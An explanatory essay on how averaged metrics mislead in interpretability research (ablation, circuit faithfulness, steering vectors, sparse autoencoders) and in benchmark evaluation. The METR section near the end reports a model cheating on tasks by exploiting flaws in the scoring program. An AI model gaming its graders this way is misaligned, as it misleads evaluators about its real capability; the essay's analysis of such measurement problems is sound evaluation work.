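Activations are the numbers a component outputs while the network processes an input. To ablate a component, researchers usually replace its activations with zeros, with their average over many prompts, or with its activations from a different prompt. The last method is called activation patching, or resample ablation. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, running an altered prompt that leads to a different answer and inserting activations from the original prompt to see which ones restore the original answer.

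Researchers have often used ablation to study how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is Mary. They usually score the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the number a model gives to each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. Adding 2 to the difference multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 7.4.

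An attention head might always add 2 to the logit of whichever name came first. Removing it would lower the score by 2 when Mary came first and raise it by 2 when John did. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the mean effect would be zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Splitting the prompts by name order would reveal what the head does, but someone who ranked heads by mean effect would have no reason to examine it.

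The average size of the effects, ignoring sign, is 2, which is more informative. But this average can't be negative, so random variation alone will push it above zero. It needs to be compared with the same average for components that should have no effect.

### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablation can understate a component's role even on a single prompt. The researchers compared two measurements for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's most likely next token. The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

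For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. The total effect should have been at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information they may need.

This happened because later layers compensated. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, removing one attention layer led a later one to raise the same token's logit by more than usual. The late MLP layers, which process each token's internal record separately, normally lower the top token's logit, but they lowered it less when an earlier layer had contributed less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. If a layer there contributes 3 to the logit and later layers make up 2.1, the measured effect of removing it is only 0.9.

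Splitting the results by prompt would not reveal this, because the compensation happens within each prompt. McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits in which one component outputs x and a later component adds something to it. In the first circuit, the later component cancels whatever the first one outputs, so the total is always zero. In the second, the later component normally adds nothing but supplies x if the first component is missing. Ablating the first component leaves the final output unchanged in both circuits, even though that component normally produces the whole output in the second circuit and has no effect on it in the first. To tell the circuits apart, a researcher has to record the later component's own output before and after the ablation.

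An earlier study had suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout but still showed self-repair. The experiment covered one model, one kind of task and whole layers, so it does not show how much individual heads compensate elsewhere. It is still good evidence that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect.

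Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to a token's internal record. In five of seven families of open models, the similarity averaged about −0.2, which means that each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. For comparison, two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, would typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

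The individual similarities behind that average of −0.2 have a large peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, where the second layer reinforces the first. Correction is also more common on some tokens than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 corrections on a line break and 7.6 on the word "sustainability". A researcher who finds something in one layer's output therefore can't assume that it will still be there after the next layer.

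### Circuit faithfulness

Researchers who think they have found a circuit usually test it by ablating everything else. If the circuit does the task, the network should still perform well. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's performance. For the sentences about John and Mary, the measure is

faithfulness = 100% × (score with only the circuit intact) / (score of the full model),

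where the score is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A result of 100% means the two scores match, and a negative result means the circuit prefers the wrong name.

Kevin Wang and others identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 and reported a faithfulness of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small, seemingly reasonable variations, which changed the result considerably.

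| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well above 100% in one version |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of average activations | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating whole components |
| Ablate at every token position, not just at those outside the proposed circuit | Lower |
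| Use more prompts to calculate the average activations | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of averaging the scores first | Much higher |

The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores 4, 4 and 0.5 on three prompts, and the circuit scores 3, 3 and 1.5. Averaging the scores first gives 7.5/8.5, or 88%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75%, 75% and 300%, which average 150%. With the second method, a single prompt can dominate the average if the full model rates the right name only slightly above the wrong one, because the percentage then has a small denominator. This probably explains why Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with a faithfulness of tens of thousands of per cent. Averaging first avoids this but gives more weight to prompts on which the full model's score is large.

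Whichever order they used, the average hid a wide spread, and scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit that scores 50% on half of the prompts and 150% on the rest averages a perfect 100% without matching the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should also have low variance, since otherwise researchers may have chosen components whose errors cancel out.

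The methods disagree partly because they require the circuit to do different things. Replacing a component's activations with their average removes only the information that varies between prompts. Every prompt in this test calls for a name, so the average preserves that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing activations with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model produce a name.

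Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known algorithm. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs that connection if the ablation uses zeros, but not if it uses activations from another input. Earlier researchers had given three automatic circuit-finding methods lower scores for missing such connections, but the methods used activations from other inputs, while the answer key used for scoring assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and used a matching answer key, all three found the correct circuit perfectly.

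The choice of replacement activations also changes the baseline score. In another of their tests, a Pythia model had to identify whether an athlete played football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations encoded the wrong sport.

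*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) goes beyond measuring the spread and searches for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. It tested three published circuits, including the one for John and Mary and another that completes the documentation of Python functions. These two circuits failed to behave like the full model on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks. The worst result tends to get worse as a researcher tries more inputs, so the share of inputs on which a circuit fails, which the paper also recommends examining, is easier to compare between studies.

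Average agreement can also be high because the model is usually right. If a model answers 90% of prompts correctly, a circuit that always gives the right answer will agree with it 90% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends scoring a circuit separately on the prompts that the full model gets right and wrong. On the second group, the circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the model fails on 100 prompts and the circuit gives the same wrong answer on 40, a different wrong answer on 25 and the right answer on 35, its agreement on this group is 40%, even though it is wrong on 65%. Even a circuit that scores well on both groups may not be the mechanism that the full model uses.

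### Steering vectors

A steering vector is an average that researchers add back into a network to change its behaviour. Suppose they want to make a model more or less sycophantic. They collect questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. For each question, they record a layer's activations with each answer and subtract one set from the other. The steering vector v is the mean of these differences:

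v = mean of (activations with the trait answer − activations with the other answer).

They add λ × v to that layer's activations while the model runs. A positive λ should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this method on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5, they measured the logit of the trait answer minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. A positive slope means steering pushes in the intended direction.

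Because every question gets the same seven values of λ, the slope for a dataset's average equals the average of the slopes for its questions. If 55% of the questions have a slope of 2 and 45% have a slope of −1, the dataset's slope is 0.65. A researcher who saw only that number would conclude that the vector works, although it shifts the model in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions.

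Tan and colleagues found that every behaviour they studied had some inputs with negative slopes. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs did. Some datasets had two clusters of slopes, and in some of these one cluster was below zero. A negative slope doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, since the steering may be too weak to reverse a strong preference. But negative slopes make the average a poor guide for anyone who needs steering to work on every input.

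Part of the variation came from a bias that averaging was supposed to remove. The two answers were labelled A and B, and Tan and colleagues randomised which label went with the trait so that the labels would cancel out of the steering vector. The models were still easier to steer towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", they were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". These biases left much of the variation unexplained in many datasets. The slopes come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how often steering would backfire in ordinary conversation.

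The individual differences that are averaged to make a steering vector may help predict how reliable it will be. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each question's difference and the finished steering vector, then averaged the results. Steering tended to be more reliable when this average was higher. Suppose two questions have differences of +1 and −0.8 along the same axis. Their mean is +0.1, so the steering vector points the same way as the first difference and opposite to the second. The two similarities are 1 and −1, and their average of zero shows that the vector does not represent a shared direction. The paper also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate clusters.

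### Ranking inputs by average importance

Feature attribution methods explain a prediction by scoring how much each of the model's inputs, or features, contributed to it. The features might be a person's age, education and working hours. SHAP, a widely used method, gives positive scores to features that raise the prediction and negative scores to those that lower it. Its software also ranks features for the model as a whole by averaging the absolute values of their scores over all the training data.

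This ranking discards the direction of each effect and how it varies between people. For example, three inputs would tie if the first scored 0.5 for everyone, the second scored 0.5 for half of the people and −0.5 for the rest, and the third scored 5 for one person in ten and zero for everyone else. Each has a mean absolute value of 0.5.

In *Summarize with Caution*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues compared four ways to rank a model's inputs: the mean absolute value of an input's scores, the range from the lowest score to the highest, the range after cutting off the top and bottom 5%, and how often the input was among the three most important for an individual. One of their models used 1994 US census data to predict whether somebody earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by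 full range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain had a higher mean absolute value than weekly working hours (0.73 to 0.43) but was among the top three inputs for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

Okeson and colleagues then interviewed seven machine learning developers, who explained a model first with the usual ranking and then with all four rankings. Five of the seven looked for disagreements between the rankings to find problems or learn more about the model. One developer followed up a ranking in a medical dataset and found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. The extra rankings also made developers less sure that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the usual ranking had encouraged overconfidence.

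The study was small, and everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the new doubts may have come from looking at the model a second time. Developers also worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings. Their plots had shown every individual score from the start, but they had still relied on the simple ranking.

### Sparse autoencoders and the tanh penalty

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in those activations, and researchers hope it will have a recognisable meaning, such as website addresses or return statements in code. Nobody has a correct list of features to check the results against, so researchers use three substitute measures.

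*L0* is the average number of features active on a token. Fewer active features should be easier to understand.

*Reconstruction error* is the difference between the original activations and the autoencoder's version of them, usually the mean squared difference.

*Loss recovered* measures how well the model still works when the autoencoder's version replaces the original activations. It is usually

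(loss with the activations ablated − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with the activations ablated − original loss).

If the original loss is 3.0, ablation raises it to 5.0, and the autoencoder raises it to 3.1, the loss recovered is 95%. But if a more damaging ablation raised the loss to 10, the same autoencoder would score 98.6%. Like faithfulness, loss recovered depends partly on how the researcher ablates.

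The usual way to keep L0 low is an L1 penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the size of each feature's activation to the autoencoder's training loss. This also shrinks the activations of features that ought to be strongly active. Suppose that the correct activation is 4 and the autoencoder minimises

(4 − f)² + f.

The best value of f is 3.5, so the reconstruction is too weak even when the autoencoder has found exactly the right feature.

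Anthropic researchers tried to solve this with the penalty that Olah and Jermyn later cited as a warning. The February edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives its formula as

(A/B) × tanh(Bf),

where A and B are constants. Near zero, this pushes an activation down as hard as an L1 penalty does. For large activations, the tanh function levels off and the push almost disappears. With A = B = 1, the slope is 1 at f = 0 but only about 0.001 at f = 4, so strong activations should no longer shrink.

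The new autoencoders did better on L0 and loss recovered together, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers examined the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Adjusting the penalty and the autoencoder's design did not fix it, and they gave up on the approach.

L0 could not have revealed the problem, because it is the sum of the features' activation frequencies. An autoencoder with 10,000 features has an L0 of 50 if every feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, and about 50 if 100 features are active on 40% of tokens and the rest on 0.1%. A plot of how often each feature is active would distinguish the two cases.

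In June 2024, Anthropic partly reconsidered its verdict on tanh after testing two newer designs, TopK and gated autoencoders. Both avoid much of the shrinkage and gave a lower reconstruction error for a given L0. Overall, they also had more features that were often active than standard autoencoders did. The researchers rated 100 features by hand without knowing which design each came from, and found no clear difference between the designs in how consistent or complex the features were.

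The team also looked separately at the most frequently active features. With a TopK autoencoder that allowed 100 active features per token, dozens of features were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely impossible to interpret. With a limit of 20 and a very large number of features in total, the most frequent features no longer looked like a problem. They therefore wrote in the update that tanh may have been less harmful than they had thought, at least for autoencoders with many features and few active at once.

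This remark is an inference from similar methods, and the update describes no new test of tanh. Elsewhere, the same update still gives tanh as an example of better metrics with less interpretable features. The blind ratings are also incomplete, because the researchers hid each feature's weakest activations, which would have revealed the design. The original metrics did not capture a real difference between those autoencoders, but it is unclear whether the difference came from tanh itself or from the settings the team used with it.

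Averages can also mislead when researchers use the finished features, because a feature's average activation depends on the length of the prompt. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave models 60 medical cases and asked for advice either as a letter from A to D or in free text. The multiple-choice version ended with an extra 50 to 60 tokens of instructions. If a medical feature has an activation of 10 on three tokens of a 150-token case and is inactive elsewhere, its average activation is 0.2. Adding 50 tokens of instructions lowers the average to 0.15, even though the feature's activations on the case are unchanged.

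Fraile Navarro and colleagues used each feature's highest activation in the prompt instead of an average. This value doesn't show where in the prompt the activation occurred, so they also examined the token at which the model chooses its answer letter. The medical features were active on the patient's story but inactive at that token. Medical information could still be present there, in the part of the model's activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. The reconstruction error was about 14% for the autoencoders used with Google's Gemma models and 34% for the one used with Qwen.

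### Automated explanation scores

People can't inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers have automated the job. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation. Another uses the explanation to predict when the feature will activate on new text, and the feature's score depends on how accurate the predictions are. Papers often compare types of autoencoder by the average score of their features.

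van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much these scores depend on the procedure. They used autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four ways of scoring. In *simulation*, the scoring model predicts the feature's activation on every token. In *detection*, it only has to pick out passages that activate the feature. They then rescored the same features after changing one part of the procedure at a time.

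To measure reliability, they calculated

(variation between features) / (variation between features + variation within each feature).

A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that differences between features are mostly noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The results for Pythia-160M were as follows.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
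|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The scores changed little when the explanation was only reworded, but they changed greatly with a new random choice of passages. The average over all features barely reflected this, as the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But under simulation, detection and one other method, the ten highest-scoring features from one random choice of passages overlapped with the ten from another little or no more than expected by chance. With 250 features, two randomly chosen sets of ten share an average of 0.4 features. A researcher who selects the "most interpretable" features for closer study may therefore be choosing almost at random.

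A low score on a new collection of text is harder to interpret, because a feature for program code may rightly score poorly on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

van der Ben and colleagues also found that the procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, and they warn against comparing scores from different papers. This is sound advice when papers use different text, since the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across the four collections. It doesn't make every comparison of averages worthless. If the noise from choosing passages is independent for each feature, averaging 250 features reduces it about sixteenfold, so a comparison within one study could still detect a real difference between designs. The study also included only three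 types of autoencoder, which may simply be similar in quality. It used one scoring model throughout and one layer of each language model.

A perfectly repeatable score might still measure the wrong thing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability metrics fail to separate trained transformers from ones with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a good score there cannot be evidence of a learned mechanism. One likely reason random networks score well is that their weights still pass on information about which words are in the text. A feature that responds to the word "dog" can then be easy to explain and predict, whether or not the network has learned to use it.

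## Benchmark scores and deployed systems

The AI system with the highest average benchmark score may not be the best one for a given group of users, because the average depends on the mix of test questions and the scoring rule. People who choose a system for a hospital or an office rarely see its internals or training curve. They compare benchmark scores and usually assume that the system with the highest average will be the best for their users.

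### Subgroups

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) uses this gap to illustrate the danger of aggregate scores. IBM's program, which had the 34.7% error rate, classified 87.9% of all the photographs correctly. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the test but about three fifths of that program's errors.

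Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare, but in medical imaging the important groups may not be labelled in the data. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in 2020. One of their examples was a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They measured the chance that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The result was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The dataset did not record drains, so the researchers had to label them before they could calculate separate results.

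Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for hidden groups without such labels. They started from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better in the setting that supplied the training data usually also do better in a new one, such as another hospital. A model that relied on a misleading shortcut, such as a marking that only one hospital puts on its X-rays, should be more accurate in the first setting and less accurate in the second. Researchers have therefore often taken the pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are uncommon.

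Their method, OODSelect, searches the new data for examples that break the pattern:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data, and measure each one's accuracy on original examples kept out of training.
2. Record whether each model classifies each example from the new setting correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and look for S new examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in the original setting.

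There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The table shows some of the results.

| New data | Correlation on all examples | Share of examples in the subset | Correlation on the subset |
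|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 70% | −0.83 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 |
| Tumour slides from one hospital | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 |
| Photographs of wild animals | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 |

A random subset of the same size had almost the same correlation as the full data. But a search like this can succeed too easily. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 images right and model B gets 75, because B corrects 12 of A's errors and makes 7 new ones. If we remove the 12 corrected images, B is worse than A on the remaining 88. Any two models that make different errors will have a subset like this, so its size alone is not remarkable. The subset becomes interesting if models not used in the search show the same pattern.

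Salaudeen and colleagues checked this by searching with 60% of their models, tuning the search with another 20%, and calculating the correlations in the table from the rest. The subsets therefore capture something that many models share. On the X-rays, the correlation was weaker but still negative when the search and the test used different families of architecture. The pattern disappeared for models that learn from both images and text and had no specific training on these tasks, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00 on the selected examples. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that either both settings were new to these models or both were already in their training data.

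The held-out models classified the same images that the search had picked, so their results do not show that new X-rays will contain the same problem. To find the affected patients in advance, a hospital would need a description of them. One category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of an X-ray subset and 61% of the full data, a difference that is statistically significant but far too small to identify the patients. Descriptions written by AI models, such as "extreme weather conditions" for the animal photographs, gave inconsistent results.

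Wrong labels could also produce a subset like this, because more accurate models disagree with them more often. The researchers found correlations mostly near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the subset. But this result doesn't rule out labelling errors on images where the models disagree with one another.

Press coverage made the result sound stronger. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), one of the researchers says that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages come from the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, and −0.3 is only a weak tendency. Even a correlation of −1 would not show that the better models do badly, since accuracy might fall only from 71% to 70% across the whole range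 of models. Still, the basic pattern does not depend on OODSelect. Teney, Lin and colleagues reported in 2023 that accuracy in the original and new settings is inversely correlated on multiple real-world datasets.

### Opposite effects on two kinds of question

Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues (2026), in *The Neighbour's Label*, studied a case where they could predict the hidden groups in advance. The model had to read five utterances of a conversation and predict the next dialogue act, which is what an utterance does, such as asking for or giving information. Evaluators often put a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, chosen for their similarity to the question. The most similar example may come from a moment earlier in the same conversation, in which case its label is the previous act. A model that copies this label will be right if the next act is the same (a continuation)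 and wrong if it changes (a transition).

The researchers gave two 7-billion-parameter models four examples each, drawn from a pool that either included or excluded earlier parts of the test conversation. On a collection of recorded meetings, where 23.2% of the cases were continuations, including the earlier parts changed the log probability of the correct act as follows. The last column weights the effects on continuations and on other cases by how common each kind was.

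| Model | Continuations | Transitions | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | +2.58 | −0.55 | +0.18 |
| Mistral | +2.40 | −0.86 | −0.10 |

Both models reacted in the same way, but the average effect was positive for Qwen and negative for Mistral. For Qwen, the effect on continuations amounts to multiplying the correct act's probability by about 13, while the average over all questions is a rise of about 20%. Accuracy rose by only 3.6 points for Qwen and 2.0 for Mistral. In the first sample of questions, the share of transitions on which Qwen wrongly repeated the previous act rose from 10% to 34%.

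Leaked labels can also make a system look worse. The team trained a simple text classifier on data split at random, so neighbouring parts of one conversation could land in both the training and test sets. Its average score fell on two of the three collections.

A small change in an average does not always hide opposite effects. On a collection of customer-service dialogues, Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.1 points overall and changed little on either kind of question. The models also did poorly on the meetings task. With examples in the prompt, they were right 9% to 16% of the time, while always repeating the previous act would have scored 23%. A more capable model might copy less. Amini and colleagues created all the leaks themselves and did not re-evaluate any published system. But of 78 earlier studies they reviewed, four had split the data in a way that permits such leaks, and another 22 did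 not clearly report how they split it.

### The wording of the prompt

A model's score depends on how evaluators phrase the questions, so some average over several phrasings to get a fairer result. In 2024, Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Comparing the average score for each wording reveals gaps like this, but it can miss changes in individual answers. If a model gets only questions 1 and 2 of a four-question test right with wording A, and only questions 3 and 4 right with wording B, it scores 50% both times, even though the wording changed the result on every question.

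The effect of a prompt's wording can differ from one question to another, which statisticians call an interaction. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that the interaction between wording and example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples, and more than 70% on two language-understanding tasks. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst on all examples, so even the prompt with the highest average score can be a poor choice for a particular question. The interaction can be hard to distinguish from random variation if a model gives different answers to the same prompt.

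A mean score over several wordings of the same questions doesn't show how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording. A model that answers every question correctly under half of the wordings and none correctly under the rest has the same mean as one that answers the same half of the questions correctly under every wording.

Sadrieh also found that gradients partly cancel during training. When a model trained on several wordings at once, the gradients from at least two wordings pointed in opposite directions for 57% of its parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' magnitude by about a fifth. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. A leaderboard of mean accuracy would show almost none of that improvement.

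### One attempt or many

When a model can try a question several times, researchers use two scores. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt at a question succeeds, and pass@k is the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Pass@1 matters to someone who will accept the first answer, but pass@k matters more if a program can check the answers, for example by running tests on code.

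The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a base model succeeds on 30% of attempts at six questions and on 2% of attempts at four harder ones. Further training raises its success rate to 80% on the first six but lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per question | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 48% |
| 10 | 66% | 60% |
| 100 | 95% | 60% |

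Yang Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They studied training that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer to a problem correct. Across tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both were given many attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

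Lucky guesses probably don't fully explain the reversal. They are a concern in the AIME mathematics competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting any given question right at least once. But Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most of the cases they checked. The reversal also appeared in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

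Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a stricter score that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this score, the trained model they examined kept its lead at large k on recent AIME problems. This supports the objection about guessing, but another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate that model was.

In another reply from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia questioned how far the finding extends. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed at every attempt. These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, which came from shorter training. But failing every attempt does not prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a success rate of 1% is still quite plausible after 256 failures in a row.

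The dispute is about which problems each model can solve, but a change in pass@k shows only the net effect of gains and losses across problems. Comparing the models' estimated success rates on each problem would show both the gains and the losses. A change in accuracy has the same limitation when a model is compressed, because it doesn't show which answers flipped.

### Scoring rules

Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model on the same questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten language models. One benchmark cut off each model's output at the first new line. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while still reasoning, so it returned empty answers. Fixing the setting raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

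Changing the program that extracts the answer from a model's text altered one score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. Small changes can still matter to a buyer who looks only at rankings. When Berriche and colleagues applied consistent settings to all the benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Their settings include a language model that judges the answers, so they describe their system as a diagnostic tool rather than a universally correct evaluator.

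The audit also shows that a strong overall pattern can coexist with unreliable rankings. A single underlying dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks, so models that did well on one task usually did well on others. But within two pairs of very similar tasks, the model rankings differed considerably, with rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if there are no ties, a correlation of 0.24 means that roughly 17 of those pairs are ordered differently on the two tasks. The differences came largely from scoring conventions, such as whether a partly correct answer earned any credit.

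In June 2026, the research organisation METR obtained three very different results for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because of a choice about scoring. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The curve can be written as

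chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b controls how quickly success declines. When t = h, the chance is exactly 50%.

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model can cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Counting these attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. An evaluator can also leave them out, but this changes the mix of tasks if the model cheats more on long ones.

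The estimates are so far apart partly because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. If b = 0.5, for example, the three horizons correspond to these success rates:

| Horizon | One-hour tasks | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 77% | 54% |
| 71 hours | 89% | 75% |
| 270 hours | 94% | 85% |

A difference of 31 points in success on eight-hour tasks thus becomes a 24-fold difference in the horizon.

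METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It had warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates are far beyond that. The 11.3-hour estimate is within the range, but it too depends on how cheating is counted. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Reporting how often the model cheated, succeeded honestly and failed honestly at each task length would let readers apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose.

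### Failures too rare for a small test

A test can also be too small to include the failures that matter. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000, a test with 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of measuring a failure rate of zero. The same model will fail about 10,000 times in a billion queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attempt to predict such failures. A query that gets a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on another attempt. The researchers estimated each query's chance of producing a dangerous answer, called its elicitation probability, from the model's own token probabilities or by sampling many answers. Estimates like these can identify the queries most likely to cause a failure even when a test produces none.

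Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) falls as a power law in n.

They fitted this relation to the ten highest-risk queries in a test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecasts are as follows.

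| Number of queries (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used small sets of queries to forecast the results for large ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

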